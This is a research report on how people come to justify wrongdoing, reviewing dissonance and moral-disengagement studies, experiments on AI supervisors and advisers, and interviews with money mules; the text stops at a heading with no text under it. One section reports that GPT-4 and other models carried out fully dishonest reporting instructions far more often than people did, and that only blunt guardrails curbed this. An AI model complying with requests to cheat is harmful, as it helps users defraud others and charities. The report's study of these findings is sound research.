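The best-known explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two conflicting thoughts. After sending the login details, the student thinks both "I am careful with my identity" and "I have just given a stranger an account in my name." They can't undo what they did, so the easiest way to feel better is to decide that the account doesn't matter much.

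In early experiments, psychologists paid people either a little or a lot to do something that went against their views. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that people who were paid little will change their views more, because the money is too little to explain what they did. If this applies to recruits, a person who opens an account for $13 has more need to justify it than someone who gets $150. This is speculative, but it suggests that low pay might not protect people from being drawn in.

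Later experiments varied how free people felt to refuse. A typical experiment had only ten students in each group and found a very large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated it with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after being reminded that they could decline, some were told to write one, and others wrote about a neutral topic.

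The replication found no significant difference in attitude change between people who felt free to refuse and people who were told to write, although the theory predicts a bigger change among those who felt free. Both groups did move towards the view they had argued for, compared with people who wrote about a neutral topic. In *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science that this shift tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that people who have to think of arguments for something find some of them persuasive. In either case, acting against one's views seems to change them a little, but the role of free choice is in doubt.

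*The Dishonesty of Honest People* (Mazar, Amir and Ariely, 2008) proposes that people want to profit from cheating but also want to think of themselves as honest, so they cheat only as much as they can without thinking worse of themselves. In one experiment, 450 students had five minutes to search up to 20 grids for pairs of numbers that add up to ten, and earned 50 cents per solved grid. Students whose work the researchers checked solved 3.5 on average. Those who kept their worksheets and reported their own scores claimed 6.2, so they cheated about a sixth as much as they could have got away with. In another experiment, raising the pay from 50 cents to $2 did not increase cheating.

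A third group in the first of these experiments claimed tokens worth 50 cents each and exchanged them for cash a few seconds later. They reported solving 9.4 grids.

Mazar and colleagues argue that a token leaves more room for interpretation than money does, much as taking a pencil from a friend feels different from taking ten cents from the friend's wallet. Handing over an account login is similar, because the student never touches anyone's savings.

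In a smaller experiment, 44 students took a test on which only some of them could cheat. Both groups then predicted the same average score on a second, supervised test, so those who could cheat evidently knew they had exaggerated their first scores. They still rated their own honesty at about 79 out of 100, compared with 85 among students who could not cheat. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a modest fall in self-image.

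The most famous result from the same paper did not replicate. In the original experiment, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments before the task did not cheat at all, while those who recalled books they had read did. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues coordinated 25 repetitions of the experiment for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*. In the main analysis of 4,674 people, the moral reminder made no detectable difference. The repetitions undermine the claim that a reminder keeps people honest, but they did not test the result with tokens.

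### How small steps add up

According to Bandura, considerate people become cruel gradually. They start with acts that make them only a little uncomfortable, the discomfort fades with repetition, and they can then do something worse. He cites a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair in a gas chamber for an extra $35 per execution. At first the guard thought about it after going home, but by the end of 126 executions, "it was just another job."

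The student's first task might be to follow a social media page for a dollar. The next might be to create an email address, then open the payment account, and finally forward money that arrives in it. Each request seems only slightly bigger than the one before, although the student would have refused the last one if it had come first. They may also begin to see themselves as someone who does "verification work". Refusing to open the next account would then mean admitting that something was wrong with the earlier ones.

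The theories differ on what changes along the way. According to dissonance theory, the student comes to believe that lending out accounts is acceptable. In Mazar and colleagues' account, each step is small enough that the student still feels honest, so a request too blatant to reinterpret should still stop them. Bandura expects even that limit to shift. We can't choose between these theories based on one guard's memories and a few single-session cheating experiments.

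A harmless first task can also mislead someone who isn't making excuses. When a customer has paid on time and nothing bad has happened, a student can reasonably conclude that the customer is trustworthy.

### What might change if the requester is an AI

Recruits could find some excuses easier to make if they believe the request comes from an AI. The ideas below are hypotheses, and researchers have begun to test some of them with AI advisers and supervisors.

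People can pass responsibility to a machine that nobody can punish or shame. Kaptein and van Helvoort's collection of excuses already includes "The computer is to blame." The student might think that the AI chose the task, so any crime is the AI's doing.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments give a good reason to doubt this. Volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter ordered them to and accepted full responsibility. Bandura points out that they obeyed more when the authority was legitimate and nearby. An AI agent on an odd-job site is neither, and although it can write that it takes full responsibility, the student may realise that this means nothing and feel more alone with the decision.

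A second hypothesis is that people feel more distant from the victim when the task comes from an AI. Milgram's volunteers obeyed less when they could see and hear the person they thought they were hurting, and Bandura thinks moral disengagement is easiest for intermediaries, who neither make the decision nor face the harm. But someone who sets up a fraudulent account for a human stranger online doesn't see the victims either. The distance comes mostly from working online, so an AI would add to it only by putting more people or steps between the worker and the victim.

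Finally, the student sees no human face that could show disapproval. Sykes and Matza suggest that people's norms and the reactions they expect from others guide their behaviour only if something brings these to mind, and that awareness of the victim may do this. An uneasy look from someone asking for the account in person might have the same effect, but an AI need not show any unease. A human who asks by text message is no easier to read. Not seeing a face could also help the student, who might find it less embarrassing to ask an AI what the account is for.

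At least one excuse, "always help a buddy," should be harder to use for an unfamiliar AI agent, because it justifies breaking a rule for a friend, unless the recruit has become attached to the agent.

### Do excuses come before the act or after it?

Sykes and Matza claimed that excuses come before the act and make it possible. Most of the evidence comes from people who had already offended, so it can't establish this. Lazarus, Hughes and colleagues, in *Fraud as legitimate retribution for colonial injustice*, interviewed online romance fraudsters who described their crimes as taking back wealth stolen under colonial rule. This idea may have helped them deceive their first victim, or they may have adopted it later to live with what they had done. The police officers in the study used some of the same kinds of excuse to justify their own conduct, so offenders are not the only people who make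 them.

Kaptein and van Helvoort's large collection of excuses doesn't help here, because they deliberately did not distinguish between reasons given before an act and reasons given after it. They report that Maruna and Copes consider this distinction the theory's most significant difficulty.

Surveys instead measure how readily people accept excuses in general. One survey statement, from *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996), is that children can't be blamed for misbehaving if their friends pressured them. Young people who accept more excuses also tend to be more aggressive. *Longitudinal Links of Individual and Collective Morality with Adolescents' Peer Aggression* cites a meta-analysis in which this association was almost twice as strong in adolescents as in children. But a survey taken at a single time can't show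 which came first. *Youth psychopathic traits and delinquent behavior among adolescents* acknowledges this limitation for the association it found, which was fairly weak.

Studies that follow people over time are more informative, and one suggests that bad behaviour leads to excuses rather than the reverse. *Disengaging from Evil* found that boys who reported more antisocial behaviour were relatively more inclined to accept excuses a year later, but boys who accepted more excuses did not go on to behave worse. Decrop and McCart (2026), in *It's Okay, Everyone Else Is Doing It*, followed 1,354 young offenders for seven years and found that their moral disengagement and their friends' delinquency declined together. This fits the idea that people learn excuses from their friends, but it does not measure the young people's own crimes.

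Experiments give the best support for the claim that excuses can come before the act, because researchers control the order of events. The students with tokens had a way to reinterpret their cheating before they reported a score, and they cheated more. Kaptein and van Helvoort cite another laboratory experiment in which people cheated more when they could pass it off as unintentional. Neither experiment shows what participants were thinking, so we can only infer from their behaviour that they used an excuse. Still, both suggest that how a requester sets up a task can matter as much as the recruit's general attitude to excuses.

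Defenders of the theory can reply that the order matters less than it seems, because someone who invents an excuse after one act can use it before the next. The results for boys support only half of this argument. Boys who behaved worse later made more excuses, but making excuses did not predict worse behaviour. However, the surveys were a year apart, and a recruit may receive a new task the day after finishing the last one, so the study could easily have missed an effect that works over days.

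## Do people do wrong more readily for an AI than for a person?

Experiments so far don't show that people do wrong more readily for an AI than for a person. In most studies, people comply somewhat less with an AI supervisor than with a human one, and dishonest advice sways them about as much from an AI as from a person. The largest difference is that AI systems carry out dishonest instructions far more often than people do.

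These experiments test some of the previous section's ideas, such as whether people find it easier to pass the blame to a machine. In some, an AI gives orders or advice, and in others, people hand a task to an AI. None of the volunteers worked for an AI agent that had recruited and paid them, so even the studies with an AI in charge only approximate a recruit's situation.

### Orders from an AI supervisor

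Lanz, Briker and Gerpott ran four experiments with 1,701 people for their 2024 article *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human than AI Supervisors*. Participants complied less with an unethical instruction when it came from an AI supervisor than when it came from a human one, partly because they saw the AI as less able to think, plan and feel. People may assume that a human manager who gives an unfair order has thought about it and has reasons, which is harder to assume about software.

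People also seem to follow an AI supervisor less when it asks them to do good. *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports six experiments in which people imagined working for a company. In the first, 180 participants said how many hours a year they would volunteer for environmental work, read an email from either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300" recommending 416 hours, and then answered again.

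The researchers measured how far each person moved from their first answer towards the recommendation, from 0 (no change) to 1 (all the way). The average was 0.67 for the human manager and 0.34 for the algorithm. This is a small effect, about 0.3 standard deviations, because answers varied so much from person to person. Three further experiments, about charity walks and donations to colleagues, found effects of 0.35 to 0.37 standard deviations.

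Xu and colleagues think people worry less about what an AI will think of them. In another experiment, they told half of the 272 participants that the supervisor would evaluate everything they did, including how much they donated to disaster relief. These participants moved further for a human (0.72) than for an AI (0.50). The others were told that the supervisor would ignore the donation, and they responded to the human and the AI with no significant difference. But when the researchers measured this worry directly in an earlier experiment, it accounted for only about a tenth of the gap between human and AI.

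The gap also shrank when the AI seemed more like a person. In the last experiment, participants moved 0.42 of the way for an AI called CyBer, which the researchers described in the third person, 0.62 for one that introduced itself with "Hi! I'm Archie," and 0.72 for a human. If this applies to other kinds of request, a name and a friendly greeting could give an AI much of a human's influence.

Nobody in these experiments gave any time or money, and the requests were all for good deeds. Being less worried about an AI's opinion could have a different effect when the request is for something wrong. A recruit might feel less pressure to please the AI, but also less shame about doing what it asks.

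### Robots that ask for tedious or harmful work

Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland have tested obedience to robots in person, once with a boring task and once with an apparently harmful one. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) describes the boring task, in which participants changed file extensions one by one. Either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot, supervised them and urged them to go on if they stopped for more than ten seconds.

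The robot got 63% of people to obey, and the human got 75%. According to SWPS University, people changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. The average time per file rose from 23 seconds under the human to 82 under the robot, a much bigger change than the fall in output. A few people who almost stopped working under the robot could explain the difference.

The Canadian study *Please Continue, We Need More Data* had a similar result. About half of its participants kept doing a tedious task for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. Working on files for too long harms nobody, so these studies show how much boredom people will put up with for a robot, not what wrongs they would commit for one.

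The Polish group's other experiment did involve apparent harm. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) adapted Milgram's obedience studies, with either a professor or a robot in charge. Whenever a "student" in the next room made a mistake, participants had to press one of ten buttons, each supposedly giving a stronger shock than the last. The student was an actor and nobody received any shocks. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the researchers screened out people who might know about Milgram's work.

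In each group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten buttons. The two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth.

Twenty people per group are too few to establish that people will hurt someone for a robot as readily as for a human, though the result looks like evidence of it. An experiment would need about 230 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one in the file-changing study. So the robot might have had somewhat less authority than the professor, or even somewhat more, and the experiment could have missed the difference.

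The experiment does show that most people still obey when a robot is in charge. But the university laboratory probably gave the robot authority that an AI agent on an odd-job site lacks, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how many recruits would obey such an agent.

### Advice from an AI

Two experiments tested whether advice from an AI makes people more willing to lie for money. An adviser can't punish anyone for ignoring advice, so people who follow it are not simply obeying.

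Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, recruited 1,572 people for a dice game. Two players each rolled a die in private and reported the number, the second after seeing the first player's report. They earned money only if the reports matched, from $0.50 each for a pair of ones to $3 each for a pair of sixes. If the first player falsely reported a six, the second could lie too and earn them both the maximum. The first players read advice before they reported.

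If everyone were honest, reports would average 3.5. First players who read no advice reported 4.22 on average, so some of them lied. Advice from an AI to be honest left the average at 4.22, but advice from an AI to be dishonest raised it to 4.99, an increase of 18% or about half a standard deviation.

The second experiment used new data and a simpler game. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die alone and report the result for £0.50 per point. One participant in ten received this money, so reporting a six instead of a one was worth 25 pence on average.

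| Advice | Average report when people didn't know the source |
|---|---|
| None | 3.98 |
| AI, in favour of honesty | 4.00 |
| Human, in favour of honesty | 3.92 |
| AI, in favour of dishonesty | 4.59 |
| Human, in favour of dishonesty | 4.58 |

Telling people that an AI had written the dishonest advice made no difference; they reported an average of 4.61. Disclosing the source didn't help in the 2021 experiment either. Participants who weren't told the source guessed it no better than chance in both experiments.

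The experiments used AI models that were already old at the time, GPT-2 (2019) in the first and GPT-J (2021) in the second. Both are many generations behind the models in today's AI agents. The researchers trained them on advice that people had written. In the second experiment they also discarded incoherent advice from both the AI and people, so that the two were of similar quality. The experiments are therefore a good test of whether people care that an adviser is an AI, but they show little about how persuasive a current AI could be.

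The 2023 experiment also tested whether people blame an AI adviser for their own actions. Participants who knew whether their advice came from an AI or a person rated who was responsible for their report, from 0 (only themselves) to 100 (only the adviser). The average was 28 with an AI adviser and 27 with a human one, so participants mostly held themselves responsible, and did so about equally in both cases.

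Participants did find lying easier to justify after dishonest advice, rating it 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 after honest advice. Again, it didn't matter whether an AI or a human had written the advice. Participants gave these ratings after reporting their die roll, so some may have been justifying a lie they had just told. Those who read dishonest advice also thought lying was more common, so the advice may have worked partly by suggesting that other people lie. Because the researchers supplied the advice, some participants may also have concluded that the researchers didn't mind if they lied.

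A more recent experiment suggests that trust in an AI adviser doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided how much to donate after talking with an AI chatbot, talking with another person, or getting no advice. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups. Giving to charity is very different from lying for money, but the result is a reason not to infer a recruit's behaviour from how much they say they trust an AI.

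### Does "the AI told me to" work on other people?

An excuse can ease someone's conscience without convincing anyone else. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people spend some of their own money to punish others who had behaved selfishly. Some of the selfish people had received advice from an AI or a human, and others had not.

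Evaluators punished selfish people less if they had followed selfish advice, and more if they had ignored advice to be generous. They held people more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a human, but punished them about as severely in both cases.

A recruit who expects sympathy for following an AI may therefore get some, at least when small sums of money are at stake. The evaluators in this experiment were ordinary participants judging selfishness, which is not a crime.

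### Handing a dishonest task to an AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on principals and the delegates who carry out tasks for them. We therefore learn most from them about the person at the top of the chain and whoever is in the middle.

In the first experiment, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen and could earn one cent for each point reported. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, perhaps partly because the rolls were not private. Others had a simple machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to tell it what to report for each roll, and about 50% when they chose example data for it to learn from. Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

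The last figure sounds worse than it is, because anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy counted as dishonest. Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* notes that between a third and a half of the dishonest people chose the most extreme setting. Still, people clearly cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the cheating, and the same pattern appeared in a second experiment where they could choose whether to delegate.

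The vagueness of the request seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't request significantly more cheating from an AI than from a person. In a similar experiment about tax, participants wanted an AI to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%, a small but real difference.

#### People refused more often than the AI did

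Köbis and colleagues then gave the instructions for the die-roll task to 975 people and to GPT-4. Each person received four sets of instructions and could earn up to 50 cents for reporting what the principal wanted. People and GPT-4 nearly always followed honest instructions. People followed fully dishonest instructions, such as a request to "cheat for the maximum", 42% of the time, and GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

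In the tax experiment, false reports took money from the Red Cross. People complied with fully dishonest instructions 26% of the time, while GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. The loss to a charity may have lowered both rates, though the two tasks differed in other ways too.

Most people gave up a bonus rather than cheat for a stranger, which is encouraging, but we don't know why they refused. Some probably thought cheating was wrong, while others may have feared that the researchers would reject their work. Refusing was also easy, because only a few cents were at stake and nobody pressed them to reconsider. It may be much harder for someone who needs $40 for the rent.

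The experiment compared human and AI delegates. Every requester was human, and the delegates knew it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would refuse an AI more or less often than they refuse a human.

That comparison matters for recruits because an AI agent often takes the place of a human go-between who might have refused. Suppose a dishonest plan needs both a go-between and a recruit to agree, and people in either role agree 42% of the time. The plan succeeds about 18% of the time with a human go-between, and about 39% of the time with an AI go-between that agrees 93% of the time. The real rates will be different, but the example shows how AI could lead to more wrongdoing even if recruits are no more willing than before.

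#### Guardrails helped only when they were blunt

The researchers also tried to make AI models refuse dishonest requests by adding short messages, called guardrails, to the models' instructions. Without any guardrail, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of the fully dishonest die-roll requests, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. The mildest guardrail was a general reminder that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and the third was an explicit ban on misreporting.

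Each message went either in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the model, or at the end of the user's request. Any of the messages made GPT-4 mostly honest. The other three models still complied with requests to cheat most of the time, unless the flat prohibition came at the end of the user's request. A user who wants the AI to cheat is unlikely to add that prohibition.

In the tax experiment, the models complied less to begin with, and several of the guardrails worked better. The tests date from January 2025 and the models are now well out of date, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how often a current AI agent would refuse. The results still show that a model can follow a specific rule while ignoring a general appeal to be good.

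### Is an AI a weak authority but a good excuse?

These results might fit together if people resist an AI that orders them to do something they don't want to do, but welcome one that gives them a reason to do what they already want. The student from the previous section, who is tempted by the $40 for opening an account, might ignore an AI's order to do it but be glad if the AI said the job was harmless. The table compares this idea with the main results.

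| Study | What people did | Does the result fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Lanz, Briker and Gerpott | Followed or refused unethical instructions at work | Yes, they complied less with an AI |
| Xu and colleagues | Imagined doing good deeds | Yes for authority, but there was no wrongdoing |
| Maj and colleagues | Changed file extensions | Yes for authority, but the task was only tedious |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Gave apparent electric shocks | No, but the groups were very small |
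| Leib and colleagues, 2021 and 2023 | Reported die rolls after advice | Partly, because human advice was just as good an excuse |
| Leib and colleagues, 2025 | Punished selfish people | Partly, because AI advice reduced punishment but not more than human advice |
| Köbis and colleagues | Had a machine report die rolls | Partly, because a vague request may be the real excuse |

There is reasonable evidence that an AI is a weak authority, although only Lanz, Briker and Gerpott's experiments found this for unethical instructions. People can also use an AI as an excuse, but none of the evidence here shows that it is a better excuse than a human.

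A simpler possible explanation is that people resist unpleasant requests and accept profitable ones, whatever role the AI has. The supervisors mostly asked for things people didn't want to do, such as working through dull files or giving up their weekends, while the dishonest advisers recommended something that paid. To rule this out, an experiment would need an AI supervisor that orders people to do something profitable and an AI adviser that recommends something unpleasant.

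People may also behave worse towards an AI when they aren't doing anything on its behalf. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) adds that it made no difference whether the machine had human-like features. The cheaters were neither obeying the machine nor using an excuse it had offered, so their behaviour fits better with the finding that people care less about an AI's opinion of them.

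This could be a disadvantage for an AI agent that hires people. Someone who feels no shame about lying to a machine may send it an old photograph and claim the payment, which would disrupt the agent's work whether it was helping a burglar or doing research for an honest company. But *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* points out that people may expect a machine to be better at spotting false statements, and that could make them more honest with it.

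### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have measured whether people hired by an AI will do something ethically doubtful for it. The easiest way to start would be to repeat Köbis and colleagues' test of human delegates, but truthfully tell half of the delegates that an AI wrote the instructions. If 42% of people comply with a human, the experiment would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points.

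A more realistic experiment would offer small paid jobs on an ordinary freelance site. An AI agent would post some and a person would post the others. The pay and wording would be the same, except for a line stating whether an AI or a person had posted the job. Some jobs would be harmless, such as checking a shop's opening hours. Others would be doubtful, such as posting a review of a product the worker has never used. The reviews would go on a website that the researchers own and the public can't see.

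The harmless jobs are essential as a comparison. If fewer people accept a dishonest job from an AI than from a person, they may just dislike working for AIs or doubt that they will be paid. The results would suggest that people are more reluctant to do wrong for an AI only if acceptance fell more for the dishonest jobs than for the harmless ones. Detecting that difference would take many more people than comparing acceptance of the dishonest jobs alone.

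Researchers should also record which workers ask what the job is for and which workers report it. They could ask a random half of the workers for their reasons before the job and the rest afterwards, which would help to show whether people form excuses before they act. Asking beforehand might make people reconsider, so some workers should get no question until the study is over.

The main obstacle is consent. Telling workers they are in an experiment may change how they behave, but they can't agree to take part without knowing about it. An ethics committee might let researchers run the study without telling workers beforehand if the jobs harm nobody, everyone gets paid, and the researchers explain the study afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

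## How does paid work for strangers draw people into fraud?

Long before AI agents could hire anyone, people did small online jobs for strangers without knowing what the jobs were for. Most of this work was lawful, but some of it supported fraud. The best evidence on how people get drawn into fraud comes from freelancers who do piecework on websites and from money mules, who let criminal money pass through their bank accounts. As far as anyone knows, all of their requesters were human.

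### Why workers rarely learn what a task is for

Gray and Suri (2019), in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, use the term "ghost work" for online work in conditions that hide or devalue the people who do it. These people label images for AI systems, caption videos and review flagged posts, often for pennies a task. The guide accompanies the book *Ghost Work*, which draws on a five-year study of workers in the United States and India. The study combined interviews, surveys and behavioural experiments, and covered Amazon Mechanical Turk and three lesser-known platforms.

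Ghost workers mostly deal with software instead of a boss. An ordinary freelancer can usually phone someone about an unpaid invoice, but a ghost worker often has nobody to call. In a 2016 survey that Gray and Suri ran with Pew Research, 30% of gig workers said they had never been paid for at least one job.

Asking questions also costs workers money. *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (Toxtli, Suri and Savage, 2021) counts messaging requesters as part of the unpaid labour that lowers workers' hourly wages. If a task pays $1 and takes six minutes, a worker earns $10 an hour. Spending another six minutes asking what the task is for cuts that to $5 an hour, and somebody else may take the task in the meantime. Gray and Suri told GeekWire that the best-paid tasks go so fast that workers have to watch for them constantly.

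A question might also annoy the requester. According to a review of the book in Jotwell, ghost workers try not to break unwritten rules, and they can lose their work through automated decisions they can't appeal. Workers therefore have good reasons not to ask about a task's purpose, though none of these studies measured how often they wanted to know and decided not to ask.

Ghost workers are less isolated than the platforms assume. Gray and Suri found that the most successful ones rely heavily on each other, so they can at least ask a colleague whether a job looks odd. Someone who answers a single advertisement has no colleagues to ask, or may be given a fake group of them, as happened to one of the money mules described below.

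### How much online piecework was abusive?

The usual figure of about 30% for "dirty" jobs on Freelancer.com comes from *Dirty Jobs* (2011), by Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues. They collected 842,199 jobs posted on the site between February 2004 and April 2011 and read a random sample of 2,000. They classed 65.4% as legitimate and 29.2% as dirty, and could not determine the purpose of the rest.

Mehta and Deshkumar cite this result as showing that about 30% of jobs involved abuse such as account creation, CAPTCHA solving and social manipulation. The total is right, but those examples were a small part of it. Account creation and CAPTCHA solving together made up less than 3% of the sample. More than half of the dirty jobs were attempts to push websites up the search results, for instance by writing filler articles, which may break a search engine's rules but is much less serious than stealing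 someone's savings.

Middlemen can stand between a recruit and the final customer. The researchers bought 500 email accounts from a seller who turned out to be an active member of Freelancer.com. The seller hired others on the site to create accounts, paying them $10 to $20 per thousand, and charged retail customers $20 per hundred. The workers who registered the accounts had no reason to meet the customers or hear what the accounts were for.

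Motoyama and colleagues note that fraudsters used accounts on Craigslist, a classified ads site, to sell stolen goods and recruit money mules. Someone paid a few cents or dollars to open an account could therefore help recruit another person, without either knowing that the other existed. But a worker who fills an order for a thousand accounts can hardly believe that the customer just wants to send emails, and probably suspects some kind of abuse without knowing which.

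### Who becomes a money mule?

Two British studies asked money mules about their experiences. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Home Office, surveyed 208 adults between December 2024 and May 2025, all of whom said they would consider, or had considered, an offer that resembled muling. Of these, 99 reported having done something the researchers counted as muling. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, all of whom they classed as unwitting.

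In 2024, Kingston, Cooper and colleagues published a report for We Fight Fraud, an organisation that works to prevent financial crime. They interviewed six former mules, monitored recruitment advertisements on social media for three months, and used data from the credit-checking company Experian on 72,000 identified mule accounts.

The 99 mules in the Home Office survey described 251 activities, and a friend, partner or relative had requested 80% of them. Some of these friendships existed only online. The 80% figure probably overstates their share of requests for criminal muling, because the survey counted anyone who had passed on money as an unpaid favour as a mule, without establishing that the money came from crime. Someone who received a flatmate's wages while the flatmate's account was frozen would count. About two-thirds of the 99 had done at least one such favour.

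Friends clearly matter in some criminal cases, though. Simon, one of the mules in Kingston and colleagues' report, had seen his friend Rich make money this way, and the same go-between put both of them in touch with the criminals. (All the mules' names here are pseudonyms.)

Estimates of how many young people recruiters approach vary widely. Kingston and colleagues cite Dutch research that puts the figure at 10%, but 57.5% of the students they surveyed at a film screening at Lancaster University said somebody had approached them. Only about 45 students answered. Rob Pickles's *'Money Mules'* (2021) reports a 2019 Irish survey in which 19% of 18- to 24-year-olds said that someone had asked them, or a person they knew, for bank details to carry out a transaction. The Irish figure includes other people's experiences, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

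In the same Irish survey, 43% of 18- to 24-year-olds thought they were likely to move money for someone in exchange for a cut. Most of the Lancaster students said they would refuse an approach from a social media contact, but when fellow students sent mock recruitment messages to 30 people, 20 submitted their information. Some may have done so because they trusted the sender.

Poverty seems to make people easier to recruit. Almost two-thirds of the mules in Experian's data earned less than £22,000 a year, and more than half had poor or very poor credit ratings. Some of those ratings may be a result of getting caught, which can ruin a person's credit, because Experian used current records. In the Home Office survey, severe financial stress was more common among mules (51%) than among people who were willing to act as mules but never had (34%). That question covered the past five years, so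 some of the mules' stress may have started after they became mules.

### From the first message to the first doubt

The first contact often looks ordinary. In the Home Office survey, 29% of the activities began with an email, 24% with a text or other message, and 18% by word of mouth. Harry, who had left school without qualifications, replied to a money-making offer on Snapchat from a rapper he had followed for years. He then opened a bank account and gave a stranger access to it, much like the student in the earlier example who considers opening an account for $40.

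Next, the recruiter needs a *cover story*, an innocent explanation for moving somebody else's money. A recruiter who is a friend can keep the story short. Andrea's colleague and Suzanne's friend both said they were having problems with their bank accounts and urgently needed to receive a payment.

Strangers have to work harder to draw people into fraud. Linda was looking for a job she could do from home and had a phone interview to work as a translator. A few days later she received a contract that paid £10 an hour and required her to receive clients' payments, keep 3% and forward the rest to her manager. She looked up how contractors get paid, and the arrangement seemed legitimate. The company sent her real articles to translate, so most of what she did each day was ordinary work.

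The first payment then causes no trouble. Linda received £50 or £60 at a time, and said the small sums "made me feel relaxed" because they seemed about right for the translations. Kathryn, who thought she was working in digital marketing, bought products on a website with money the company put into her cryptocurrency account. The purchases grew from £10 to more than £1,000 as the company "promoted" her. She also put in some of her own money and was able to withdraw it once, which gave her confidence.

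People tend to start having doubts when the job stops matching the cover story. Josh had applied to distribute products, but within 24 hours he received money to send abroad and no products. His contact dodged his questions. Linda began to have doubts after six days, when she happened to fill in the Home Office survey and recognised her own job in it.

People who have doubts don't always stop. Josh went to the post office anyway and was filling in the transfer form when he asked his parents for advice. They told him to abandon it, and he walked out. Kathryn's bank warned her about the investment, which confused her because she thought she had a job. Her recruiter added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who told her not to worry. She then borrowed £40,000, put it into the scheme and couldn't get it back.

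Speed also helps recruiters. One mule said of the constant messages that "there was no chance for me to sit back and think". If reassurance failed, some recruiters tried guilt, for instance by accusing a mule of endangering their livelihood, and others made threats.

### Do the mules' reasons count as excuses?

Many of the mules' reasons resemble the techniques of Sykes and Matza or the mechanisms of Bandura, but each also has another explanation.

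| Words | Who used them | Closest type of excuse | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "doing a favour for a friend" | Several mules in the Home Office study | Appeal to higher loyalties | They believed it was only a favour |
| "everyone was doing it like left, right and centre" | Rich | Diffusion of responsibility | He had seen others do it and concluded it was safe |
| "I didn't believe it was laundering as such" | Adam | Euphemistic labelling | The recruiter's explanation had partly convinced him |
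| "because I wasn't harmed" | A mule in the Home Office study | Denial of injury | They had thought only about the risk to themselves |
| "desperate times and desperate need" | Adam | Denial of responsibility | He really was short of money |
| "You don't need to sell drugs" | Recruiters, according to a support worker | Advantageous comparison | It was a sales pitch |

Jeffreson and colleagues found that their interviewees had hardly thought about law or morality when they agreed, because they didn't realise they were doing anything wrong. "A favour" may therefore have been an accurate description of what they thought they were doing, rather than an excuse. Andrea moved £300,000 for her colleague and turned down the payment he offered, which makes little sense if she knew the money was criminal.

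Adam fits the theory better. He had enough doubt to ask where the money came from. The recruiter said it came from offshore accounts and that people were needed to distribute it. Adam accepted this answer, though it explained very little, and later said that "the red flags were there".

The last row of the table shows that excuses can come from the recruiter. A recruiter who says that muling is safer than dealing drugs supplies the comparison, so the mule doesn't have to invent it. A cover story about a frozen account also makes a bank transfer seem like a favor to a friend before the mule has thought about it. This supports the idea that excuses can come before the act, but both studies relied on interviews held long after most of the events, and memory and embarrassment could have changed what people said.

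### When debt and threats explain more

Adam lived in a damp caravan and couldn't afford the £500 or so he needed for his car. He had been trying to ignore an acquaintance's posts about quick money, but replied when he ran short. The recruiter looked through his accounts, saw his existing loans and offered to put him in touch with someone who could clear them. Adam felt overwhelming relief and said yes. His money problems and that relief are enough to explain his decision, without a theory of moral disengagement.

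The recruiters took out another loan in Adam's name and moved the money elsewhere. When he disputed the payments, one of the recruiters phoned him, accused him of betrayal and said he knew where Adam lived. Josh's recruiters, who had his address and a copy of his passport, made a similar threat when he refused to send the money.

Leanne's partner had cut her off from her family and friends before he told her to move money through her account for £50. When she cancelled the recurring payment he had set up, he raped her. Her part in the scheme ended only when she escaped from him. He coerced her into making the transfers, so it makes little sense to ask how she justified them.

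About 37 of the 99 mules in the Home Office survey said they had moved money at least once because someone made them. The survey didn't record how they were pressured, which could have ranged from nagging to violence. Still, anyone studying their excuses without considering pressure would misunderstand many of them.

### How clear is the line between unwitting and witting?

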